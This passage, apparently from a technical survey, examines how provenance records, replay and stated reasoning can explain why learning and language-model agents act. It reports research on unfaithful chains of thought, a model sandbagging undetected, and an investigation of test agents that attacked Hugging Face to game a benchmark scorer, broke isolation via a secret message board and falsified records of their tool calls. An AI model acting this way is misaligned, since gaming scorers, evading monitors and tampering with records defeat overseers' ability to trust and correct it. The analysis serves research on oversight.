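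Halpern's definition also doesn't specify the correct way to remove a reward. Suppose the variables are the sizes of the three rewards, each either 0 or 1, and the trials stay as recorded. The third reward is the only cause, and neither of the other two is even part of a cause. If the third reward is 1, the estimate is at least 0.5 whatever the others were, and if it is 0, the estimate is at most 0.375. If we add variables for the agent's choice on each trial, so that a low reward can make it choose right again, all three rewards become causes.

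On this account, causation is always relative to a model, and small changes to the model can change what counts as a cause. In the forest fire example, where either the match or the lightning was enough, we could add variables for whether the fire came from the match alone, the lightning alone or both. The match and the lightning then each become a cause on their own. If we add only the variable for "the match without the lightning", the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one. Halpern regards this as a strength, because the variables in a model reflect what the person asking cares about.

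Defining causes relative to a model leaves a lot to the modeller. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl say that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that whoever chooses a model should justify it.

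A causal assertion about a learning agent in a provenance record is therefore incomplete unless it specifies its counterfactual. "The third reward caused the fourth choice" should be something like "with a third reward of 0 and the first two trials as recorded, the agent would have picked right". Rege says any such claim must specify what is altered, what happens to later data, and which outcome is measured. The 2007 format for causal assertions records an effect and its causes. It needs no field for these choices when an agent's rules are fixed and the record covers a single run.

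Halpern's version also excludes feedback, because its variables must be ordered so that earlier ones can affect later ones but not the reverse. Learning is a feedback loop in which experience changes the estimates and the estimates determine what the agent experiences next. A modeller can avoid the loop by giving every trial its own variables. The two-option agent would then need ten variables: a choice, a reward and an estimate for each of three trials, plus the final choice. A large network has millions of parameters or more, and each would need a new variable after every update.

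### What a complete derivation record contains

A recorder could perhaps avoid all these choices by leaving out counterfactuals and recording only what each part of a model was derived from. For a neural network, such a record would be correct but tell us very little.

Training usually works through the examples in small batches. For each batch, the training program changes each parameter slightly to reduce the model's error. The change depends on the examples in the batch and on the current values of most other parameters. After one step, almost every parameter derives from every example in the first batch. After two steps, it derives from every example in both batches, partly through the other parameters. With 10,000 examples in batches of 100, almost every parameter derives from every example after 100 steps. Exceptions include parameters that represent words that have not yet appeared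 in training.

Using the PROV standard, a recorder could add a *wasDerivedFrom* link from each parameter to each training example. A small network with a million parameters would then have about ten billion links, nearly all of them correct. But for any action the model took, the links would lead back to the whole training set, so a list of the training examples would be just as informative. If the Lisbon assistant learns from travellers' ratings, its choice of the 140-euro room would derive from every rating, including one from a traveller who was annoyed about breakfast.

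To get a narrower answer, developers have to restrict which training data each output can depend on before they train the model. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) does this to protect confidential data. It divides the training data into security domains and requires each output to depend only on the domains the user has permission to access. A record for such a model could correctly rule out whole domains as causes of an output, but it would not show which examples in the remaining domains mattered.

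### Provenance polynomials and PrIU

A list of inputs can also be too crude for a database. Researchers call the list of rows that contributed to a query result its why-provenance. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) proposed also recording how the rows contributed. Their method labels each row and combines the labels as the query runs. It multiplies the labels of rows that are used together, and if there are several ways to get the same result, it adds the labels for each way.

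Their example is a table with three rows: (a, b, c), labelled p; (d, b, e), labelled r; and (f, g, e), labelled s. A query pairs up rows that have the same value in the second column or in the third, and can also pair a row with itself. From each pair it takes the first value of one row and the third value of the other. Two of the results have the same why-provenance but different polynomials:

| Result | Why-provenance | Polynomial |
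|---|---|---|
| (d, e) | r, s | 2r² + rs |
| (f, e) | r, s | 2s² + rs |

The polynomial 2r² + rs means that there are three ways to obtain (d, e). Two use row r twice, and the third uses r and s together. Setting r to 0 shows what happens if somebody deletes row r. The polynomial for (d, e) becomes 0, so that result disappears, but the polynomial for (f, e) becomes 2s², so that result remains. This is an algebraic version of the but-for test, and it shows that row r was a but-for cause of (d, e) but not of (f, e). The why-provenance could not have shown this difference.

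In *PrIU*, Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020) extended the method to training regression models, which predict a number or a category from a weighted sum of inputs. They wanted to remove faulty examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They gave each example a label and expressed the model's parameters as a sum of numerical contributions, each multiplied by the labels of the examples that produced it.

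The two-option agent's estimate for left is in effect a regression model with one parameter, so we can write out its polynomial in full. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the labels of the three experiences, and count repeated uses of the same experience only once:

estimate = ½(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) − ¼(e₁e₂ + e₁e₃ + e₂e₃) + ⅛e₁e₂e₃

With every label set to 1, the estimate is 0.875. If we set any one label to 0, it is 0.75, the same as when we dropped one experience and kept the other two updates. The formula gives the right estimate for any combination of missing experiences. We can't use it to work out what would have happened if the agent had gone back to right, because it contains only the experiences the agent actually had. PrIU has the same limit. It removes examples from the recorded batches and keeps the rest, so it computes the same kind of result as replay.

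These polynomials also grow quickly, from seven terms for three experiences to more than a million for twenty. Wu and colleagues avoid writing them out by storing certain totals for each batch during the original training. When somebody removes examples, their program subtracts those examples' share from the totals and repeats the updates, which takes much less work than training again. Linear regression suits this method because its updates involve only addition and multiplication. Logistic regression, which predicts categories, also involves a curve, so the researchers replace the main part of the curve with a million short straight lines.

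In one set of experiments, researchers corrupted between 0.01% and 20% of the training examples, trained a model, and then removed the corrupted examples. When these made up less than 1% of the data, PrIU was up to about a hundred times as fast as retraining for linear regression and up to about 23 times as fast for logistic regression. The updated models were exactly as accurate on new data as retrained ones, even after the removal of 20% of the examples. The times don't include collecting the provenance during the original training, so the method is most useful for removing many different groups of examples in turn. On a data set in which most values were zero, the gain in speed was only 10%.

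Wu and colleagues also prove that the contributions in the polynomial record may not settle, even under conditions in which the model's parameters do. The contributions settle on average if the record ignores repeated uses of the same example. This loses some detail about how each example contributed, but the lost detail doesn't matter for deletion.

The method covers linear and logistic regression with L2 regularisation, a common way of keeping parameters small, but not deep neural networks. For logistic regression, the straight lines that replace the curve depend on the parameters, which change when examples are removed. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting error is small if only a small share of the examples is removed. Their analysis assumes that the training problem has a single best solution, which is generally not true for deep networks. The parameters of different layers in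 a deep network also multiply one another, which makes each example's contribution much harder to separate. Researchers working on these networks usually have to settle for estimates of each example's influence.

### The four conditions for a learning agent

For fixed designs, recording why an agent acted is easiest when the possible causes are finite and named, and a readable, unchanging rule links them to actions. Some of these conditions still partly hold for a learning agent.

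The causes of an agent's action are still finite, because the agent has had a finite number of experiences. A developer can list the types of experience in advance, such as observations, rewards and updates. But nobody can list the individual experiences before the agent starts, because its own choices help determine which ones it has. The list is available afterwards, but for a neural network it includes nearly everything in the training data.

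Experiences can have names too, as long as each name includes the time. A reward of 1 on the first trial and a reward of 1 on the third had different effects, so Rege treats each occurrence as a separate thing to explain. But the cause may be a group of experiences. Twenty experiences can form more than a million groups, and a record can't usefully have an assertion ready for each. The implicit knowledge in a neural network has no names.

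We can read the two-option agent's rules for choosing and learning, yet we still got four different answers about what caused its choice. So readable rules are not enough to identify the cause if it is unclear what to hold fixed. With a neural network, the rule that maps inputs to actions is also too complicated to read. A program can run the network on a changed input and check whether the action changes, but nobody can work this out by reading the parameters, whereas they could by reading the beer robot's plans.

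The fourth condition, that the rule stays the same, fails at every update. If choosing left gives a reward of 1 again on the fourth trial, the agent's estimate rises to 0.9375, and anyone who looks it up afterwards will find a number that played no part in that choice. Saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters, before every action that follows an update solves this. An agent whose parameters are frozen after learning needs only one checkpoint. With the right checkpoint and the original inputs, an investigator can test what in the agent's situation led to the action. To find out which experiences led to those parameters, they also need the agent's training history.

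## Do a language-model agent's traces and stated reasons show why it acted?

Suppose the Lisbon assistant is a frozen learned agent. Its software puts the traveller's request, the exchange rate and the two hotel offers into a prompt, and carries out the booking call that the language model returns. A recorder can save all this text, but the text doesn't show which part of the prompt made the model choose the 140-euro room.

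### What PROV-AGENT and Pollard record

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to workflows that include language-model agents. It records each model call as an activity that used a prompt and a particular model and generated a response. The model's entry gives its name, provider and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Each tool run is another activity, with its own inputs and outputs, and a *wasInformedBy* link connects it to any model calls it relied on. The same graph contains the ordinary tasks and data around the agent, so a reader can trace a decision back to a sensor reading or forward to a finished product.

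They built the scheme into Flowcept, an open-source program for recording scientific workflows. A developer adds one line above the code of each tool and wraps the model. Flowcept then captures the prompts, responses, settings and tool results. According to Flowcept's *Data Schemas*, the program stores everything in two types of record, one for workflows and one for tasks, and links the records by identifier.

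Souza and colleagues designed the scheme for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer lays down each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several options for the next layer, and a scoring routine rates them. An agent that uses GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision also goes into the prompt for the next layer, so a single mistake could spread through thousands of layers. The live connection to the printer was still under development, so the researchers tested their queries on a workflow that imitates it.

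One query is meant to retrieve the agent's decision at layer 2, the available scores and the reasoning behind the decision. It finds the tool run that produced the decision, then retrieves the scores and the model's response, so the "reasoning" is whatever the model wrote. Another query is meant to show how a decision influenced later activities, and follows the links from each decision to the next. Since every decision is an input to the one after it, this query returns all the later layers, even if the earlier decision had no effect on what the model did in them.

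Pollard, a more recent system, gives each step an identity that depends on its history. Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, define the identifier of a step as

I = H(parent, kind, attempt, input)

where H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. (The full formula also includes a fixed label for this type of fingerprint.) The parent is the identifier of the step before it, so each fingerprint depends on the whole path that led to the step. If the Lisbon assistant runs the same hotel search before and after the traveller changes their budget, Pollard treats these as two different steps. Systems that reuse a stored result whenever the tool and its arguments match would treat them as one. When Syed and Silaghi tested a cache of that kind, it reused results across different histories 930 times.

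Pollard also records refusals. If a step would break a spending limit or a policy, the software blocks it and stores a fingerprint of the blocked step. Someone who asks why the assistant didn't book a third hotel might find that it tried to and the software stopped it. The record doesn't include options that the model passed over without trying.

In strict replay, Pollard returns the stored result of each step without running the model or tool again. Syed and Silaghi observed 155 such replays and found no outside calls. An investigator can use strict replay to go through a run exactly as it happened, but not to test how changing an input would affect it. Changing an input also changes the identifier, and the replay stops because there is no stored result for the new one.

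Syed and Silaghi say that Pollard does not infer "claim level evidence, semantic justification, or factual support". They add that it can't check whether a model's response was true or restore the outside world to an earlier state, and that it misses any operation the developer didn't wrap. A step's identifier also depends on more than what caused the step. If the exchange rate changes by a cent, every later step on that path gets a new identifier, even a booking that would have been the same anyway.

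### Observed and assumed links

For the Lisbon booking, a record of this kind would support some causal links much better than others.

| Link | Evidence for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model call used this prompt | The wrapper sent the prompt | Observed |
| The model call generated this response | The wrapper received the response | Observed |
| The booking ran because the response contained a booking call | The software runs every valid call | Holds by construction |
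| The offer number in the booking came from the hotel search | The same number appears in both | Inferred from the match |
| The cancellation terms led to the choice of room | They were in the prompt | Assumed |
| The exchange rate led to the choice of room | It was in the prompt | Assumed |

The prompt as a whole was a cause, because the model would not have booked a room in Lisbon if the prompt had been empty, but that doesn't mean every sentence in it was a cause. The same evidence supports the last two links, although the first is probably true and the second probably false. Readers can easily make the mistake of inferring "this fact in the prompt led to the action" from "the model call used this prompt", especially when the graph is large and well connected.

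Some systems build a similar assumption into the record. Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* links each action of a coding agent to the one before it with *wasInformedBy*, and calls the result a causal chain. In the paper's sample trace, the agent runs some tests and then tries a command that the software blocks because a policy forbids network commands. The chain links the blocked command to the tests, but nothing in the trace shows that the tests led to it. A separate policy field records the reason for the refusal. The links give only the order of actions, which is useful for telling which ran one after another and which ran at the same time. The system can also suggest which actions to replay to answer a what-if question, but it doesn't run the replay.

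### Stated reasons and faithfulness

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The Lisbon assistant might write "the traveller may need to cancel, so the refundable room is safer" and then book the 140-euro room. In that sentence the agent asserts what caused its own action, a link that the rest of the record lacks. Whether the record should give this as the reason for the booking depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are those that produced the action.

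Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought may be one of the causes of a model's answer, because the model takes the text as input when it produces the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the text considerably more in some tasks than in others. A chain of thought can therefore include reasons that didn't affect the answer and omit factors that did.

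Most experiments test for the second problem, because researchers can plant a factor and see whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a particular answer. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the researchers trained models in a setting where exploiting a hint earned a higher reward, the models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

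Young ran a larger test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six types of hint that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. The main analysis left out one type of hint because it only reordered the options and added no text for the model to mention. The other five produced 10,276 influenced answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

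| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
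| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 detected an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size was a weak predictor of the rate.

These rates are higher than those from 2025, but this doesn't show that models have become more faithful. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the judge counted more things as an acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. The choice of judge also matters a great deal. With the professor hint, the models appeared to hide the influence about half the time under one method and almost never under the other.

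The study may also overcount how often hints influenced answers. It compares one answer without the hint to one answer with it, so some models may have switched to the suggested answer by chance. Their chains of thought would then have been right not to mention the hint. Chance switches would make up the largest share of cases for the weakest of the five hints, the reminder of a previous answer, which also had the lowest rate of acknowledgement. Changing only the order of the options produced 186 switches. If a similar number happened by chance with the reminder, they would be more than a quarter of its 650 cases.

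Using a rough keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A recorder that saves only the final answer would therefore lose most of these mentions, and some providers don't show customers the full chain of thought.

A chain of thought can also become less useful when a new model replaces an old one. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.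 OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside unrelated text.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes intermediate results through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its calculation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. A provenance record for such a model could be complete in every other respect and contain no stated reason.

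### Altered replay

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason through altered replay, which means restoring the agent to the moment before it acted, changing one thing, and letting it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that an agent acted because of its history should rest on such a test or on an estimation method checked against such tests. A person reading a finished trace can't tell a cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

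An experiment can also change where a message appears to come from, instead of removing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe one in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to point out the error. The apparent source of a text can therefore be a cause of what a model does, and a recorder that saves the words of a prompt but not the labels showing who wrote each part would miss it.

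When an investigator changes one part of a situation, the rest has to fit the change. Suppose the Lisbon assistant booked a room for the wrong dates and then sent an apology. If an investigator corrects the dates in the conversation but leaves the wrong booking in the hotel's system, the assistant faces a situation that could never have occurred. To find the full effect of the mistake, the investigator would need to return to a point before the booking or change both the conversation and the hotel's system.

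Language models also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single altered replay isn't enough. Suppose the traveller's partner sent a message saying the trip might be called off, and the assistant booked the refundable room. An investigator replays the choice 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. The assistant books the refundable room 80 times with the message and 30 times without it, so the message clearly made this booking more likely. But the replays don't show whether the one booking that took place would have happened without the message, which is what the traveller wants to know.

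Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how far such numbers can answer this question. Imagine that we could run each of 100 replays twice with exactly the same luck, once with the message and once without. We know the totals in the following table but not the four numbers inside it:

| | Refundable room without the message | Cheaper room without the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable room with the message | a | b | 80 |
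| Cheaper room with the message | c | d | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The message was necessary in the b cases, where the assistant books the refundable room only if it has the message. Since the actual run is one of the 80 in the top row, the probability that the message was necessary is b divided by 80. In at most 30 of those 80 runs, the assistant would have booked the refundable room without the message, so b is at least 50. And b can't be more than 70, because the assistant books the cheaper room without the message in only 70 runs. The probability is therefore between 50/80 and 70/80, or 62.5% to 87.5%.

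More replays would not close this gap, but an extra assumption could. If the message never made the assistant choose the cheaper room when it would otherwise have chosen the refundable one, then c is zero and the probability is exactly 62.5%. This assumption seems reasonable for this message, but it is hard to be sure because any extra text can distract a language model. Having only 100 replays of each kind adds a separate uncertainty. With the usual 95% margin of error, the lower limit could be anywhere from about 49% to 73%.

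### Randomness in model serving

Part of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero makes it always pick the most likely word, but this doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, in standard computer arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers usually process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and everything after it may then change too. The provider may also update the model or its software between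 the original run and the replay.

The agent's surroundings can also be random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured this using 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail. They had a fixed program choose the actions instead of a language model, then restored each state and compared what happened next with the original run. Although each restored state's fingerprint matched the original's, what happened next differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

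The saved states did not include the computer's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every continuation matched the original. Five copies restored from the same state agreed with one another in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Comparing only final results would also have missed it, since those never differed. An investigator should therefore replay the unaltered history first and compare it with the original run, although the experiment doesn't show how much such errors affect an agent that uses a language model.

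An operator who controls the hardware, the software and the random numbers can in principle get exact replay. They could then run the Lisbon assistant with and without the message using the same random numbers, and fill in the table directly. But the answer would depend on the order in which the software lists the options. Suppose the assistant chooses in one step, using a random number between 0 and 1, and two programs both book the refundable room 80% of the time with the message and 30% without it. The first program always lists the refundable room first, so it picks that room for numbers below 0.8 with the message and below 0.3 without it. The message is necessary for numbers between 0.3 and 0.8, or 62.5% of the refundable bookings made with the message. The second program lists the likelier option first, as some do. Without the message that is the cheaper room, so the program picks the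 refundable room only for numbers above 0.7. The message is then necessary for every number below 0.7, or 87.5% of the refundable bookings made with the message.

Fixing the randomness therefore helps to reproduce a run and to find faults in a replay system. It doesn't improve our answer about the message's effect unless we care how this particular program uses its random numbers. Users of hosted models often can't replay a run exactly, but they can compare rates over many replays, which is enough to show whether the message made a difference on average.

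### Locating the agent and step behind a failure

When a group of agents fails at a task, developers usually want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems of language-model agents. People labelled each log with the agent most responsible and the step where the error occurred, and the benchmark tests whether automated methods can identify both. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

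The benchmark uses a but-for test to define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. The methods that look for this step mostly read the log without carrying out the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the example of AgentLocate, a 2026 system that adopts this definition but has a language model estimate the answer by reasoning about the log. The definition also needs adjusting for agents that behave randomly. If a task fails in 80 of 100 replays without a correction and in 30 of 100 with it, it isn't obvious whether the correction "turned failure into success".

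Labels that describe what an agent did are useful for comparing agents. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into 120 categories and reports that carrying out steps made up 29.5% of one coding agent's labelled actions, compared with 17.3% of another's. But a type of behaviour can be common in failed runs without causing the failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention MAST, a widely used list of 14 types of failure. The MAST study found that failures to check work properly were also frequent in successful runs.

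Newer studies plant errors so that the cause of each failure is known. Who&When Pro, from 2026, replays a recorded run up to a certain step, inserts one error and lets the agents continue. This produced 12,326 labelled failures. The labels are more trustworthy than a reader's judgement, although planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own. Other systems, such as DoVer and REFLECT, test a suspected cause by changing a step or adding a correction and running the agents again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement, for any of these systems, of how closely the replays match the original run.

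A step can also go wrong because of damage done much earlier. In ChainSWE, another 2026 benchmark, coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to build on what earlier fixes had left behind. A method that looks for the error only in the run that failed would put the blame in the wrong place. (Agents that keep notes between runs can carry mistakes forward in the same way.)

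### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what an investigator can learn from records of real agents.

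The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the full chains of thought, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Messages on the board also showed who had asked whom to do what. The researchers picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

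These are mostly observed links, but even they required some interpretation. The word "PHASEONE" appears throughout the messages, and the researchers first took it for a stage of a project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. This confusion would have been less likely if the agents had used identifiers assigned by a recorder.

The motive was harder to establish. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the benchmark's automatic scorer, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that this reason appeared most often in the chains of thought of agents that joined the attack. It also fits the activity on the board before the attack, which was mostly about getting around the scorer. Many agents had also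 already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so correct answers would have been little use to them.

The explanation also involves a false belief. The agents had found a way to produce the codes they needed to submit, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. A record of how the scorer worked could not have explained the agents' behaviour, because they were acting on what they thought it did. An investigator could look up a belief like this in a list for the beer robot, but the researchers had to piece this one together from what the agents wrote.

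The researchers could not be fully sure what the agents had done, because in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different tool call from the one that ran. The cases the researchers noticed were small, easily spotted tests, but there may have been others that were better hidden. Recorded tool calls are normally better evidence than an agent's own account, but these agents tried to alter the record of their actions and showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them.

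The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to search and classify them, and found those agents often unreliable. One search found that at least 20% of the agents being studied had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%. The data was also missing a small part of the studied agents' communication.

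The researchers could not use altered replay on the internal OpenAI model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own staff. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. They therefore could not test whether the main model's agents would still have joined the attack if they had known that the scorer wasn't going to read their transcripts.

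## Can a record follow what an agent writes to its beliefs, memory and skills?

Some agents learn by writing things down. The Lisbon assistant might save a note about the traveller, a robot might add a belief, and a coding agent might store a procedure that worked. It is easy to record each new item but harder to record what it is based on, and without that information nobody can tell what else to change when an item proves false. AI researchers were working on this problem in the 1970s, for programs that reason with explicit beliefs.

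### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system stores each belief with its justifications. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, summarise the two classic designs. Doyle's 1979 system relabels beliefs when a justification they depend on fails. De Kleer's 1986 system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. A belief with the label {A, B}, {C} holds if A and B are both true, or if C is. If A proves false, the label shows that the belief still holds as long as C does. The label works like Green and colleagues' polynomial AB + C, but without the counts.

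Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, in *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, added truth maintenance to Jason, the system that runs the beer robot. Their example is an agent that buys shares. Another agent tells it that a company's sales are up. The buyer has a plan for such messages, which applies if it trusts the sender and believes the company is well managed. The plan adds the belief that the shares are good to buy, and Jason stores this justification:

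(good to buy, [sales up, well managed, sender trustworthy])

The programmer doesn't have to write it. Jason marks the new belief with the name of the plan, then finds the supporting beliefs in the plan's trigger and condition. To withdraw a belief, the algorithm does three things:

1. It deletes every justification that relies on the belief.
2. For each justification of the belief itself, it withdraws the least reliable supporting belief, so that the agent can't derive the same conclusion again.
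3. It deletes the belief.

An optional fourth step deletes any belief that has no justification left. Suppose the agent learns that the company is not well managed. With the fourth step, it also stops believing that the shares are good to buy, unless it has another justification. Without this step, the agent keeps the belief as long as nothing contradicts it. Alechina and colleagues offer both versions because keeping such beliefs may suit some applications, but doing so can leave an investigator with a belief that no longer has a recorded reason.

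A justification is only as reliable as its weakest supporting belief, and a belief is as reliable as its best justification. If the agent rates the sales report 3, the management 7 and the sender 6, "good to buy" gets a 3. The agent might then see in the news that a rival's shares have risen, and conclude through another plan that the first company's shares are not good to buy. If that conclusion is rated 8, the agent drops the "good to buy" belief. By default, the agent prefers what it has observed to what others have told it.

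The running time grows only in proportion to the number of beliefs and the total length of the plans' conditions. But the algorithm revises beliefs, not plans or intentions, so if the agent has already decided to buy, the programmer must write a plan that makes it reconsider.

### Recording changes to a runtime model

Truth maintenance keeps an agent's current beliefs consistent, but someone who asks a month later why the agent bought the shares also needs the beliefs it has since deleted. *Automated Provenance Collection of Runtime Model Evolution to Enable Explanation* (Reynolds, 2024) develops a way to keep such a history for self-adaptive software, which adjusts itself as conditions change. This software can keep a runtime model, a description of the system that it updates as it runs. Separate processes monitor the system, analyse what they find, plan a response and carry it out, sharing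 information through the model.

Reynolds's recorder, Cronista, detects each time a process reads or changes the model and records it in PROV's terms. In a heating system, the record might show that the planning process read the desired temperature and then wrote a new boiler setting. Every change creates a new version of the value with its own identifier, because otherwise a setting that a process reads, adjusts and writes back would seem to be derived from itself. Developers don't have to decide what to log, because a code generator or an aspect inserts the recording code wherever the program uses the model. The store can discard old periods of history to save space.

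In the first case study, software controlled traffic in a simulation. The record showed a setting called the jam threshold falling to its minimum, and Reynolds used database queries to trace a defect to its root cause. The second case study, of a checkers program, showed that the method also works on software that wasn't built around a formal model. Reynolds compared running time and memory use with and without recording, over ten traffic simulations of 200 steps each. He concludes that recording takes some extra development effort but leaves the system's speed "minimally changed", and that developers can reduce the overhead by recording in less detail.

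Like PROV's *used* relation, Cronista's records show which values a process read before it changed something, but not which of those values affected the change. A reader has to look at the program to find that out.

### How a note loses its source

Agents built on language models usually store what they learn as ordinary text. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual procedure. When new messages arrive, the software searches the memory for related entries and gives both to a language model, which writes new entries that may be facts, corrections or summaries. Later searches find these entries too, so the model writes memories from earlier memories. In one test on long conversations, the model wrote 967 entries from 2,795 turns. A summary can repeat a detail from an older summary without the store recording any connection between the two.

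A note can lose its source as soon as the model writes it. Suppose the Lisbon assistant reads on a hotel's web page that the traveller prefers refundable rates, and saves the note "The traveller prefers refundable rates". Anyone who reads the note will assume that the traveller said so.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations to test how often this happens. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one conversation, while in the other the same claim came only from a tool or the assistant and the user never adopted it. Seven language models then wrote memories of these conversations under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

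In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models wrote some notes that implied more authority than the source had. In the other, the model left out all 350 claims that didn't come from the user. Across all combinations, the models left out 74.0% of such claims, stored 17.8% in a misleading form and stored 8.2% with enough information about the source. So about two thirds of the claims they stored were misleading about their source. Misleading notes appeared in 55.8% of cases when the researchers required the models to keep the claim, but in 9.9% when the instructions also required them to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty.

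Zhan and colleagues also gave models a stored claim and a later task that depended on it. The models were supposed to act on the claim only if it came from the user.

| What the model received | Acted when it shouldn't have | Acted when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
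| The claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models had no way to tell the two cases apart. Describing the source in the text of the note helped only a little, so storing it in a separate field seems better. The labels in this test were correct by design. In a test of a complete system, a model predicted the labels, and forbidden actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none without reducing the number of permitted tasks completed. That system used only one choice of models, and others may do worse. Even with correct labels on the bare claims, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases.

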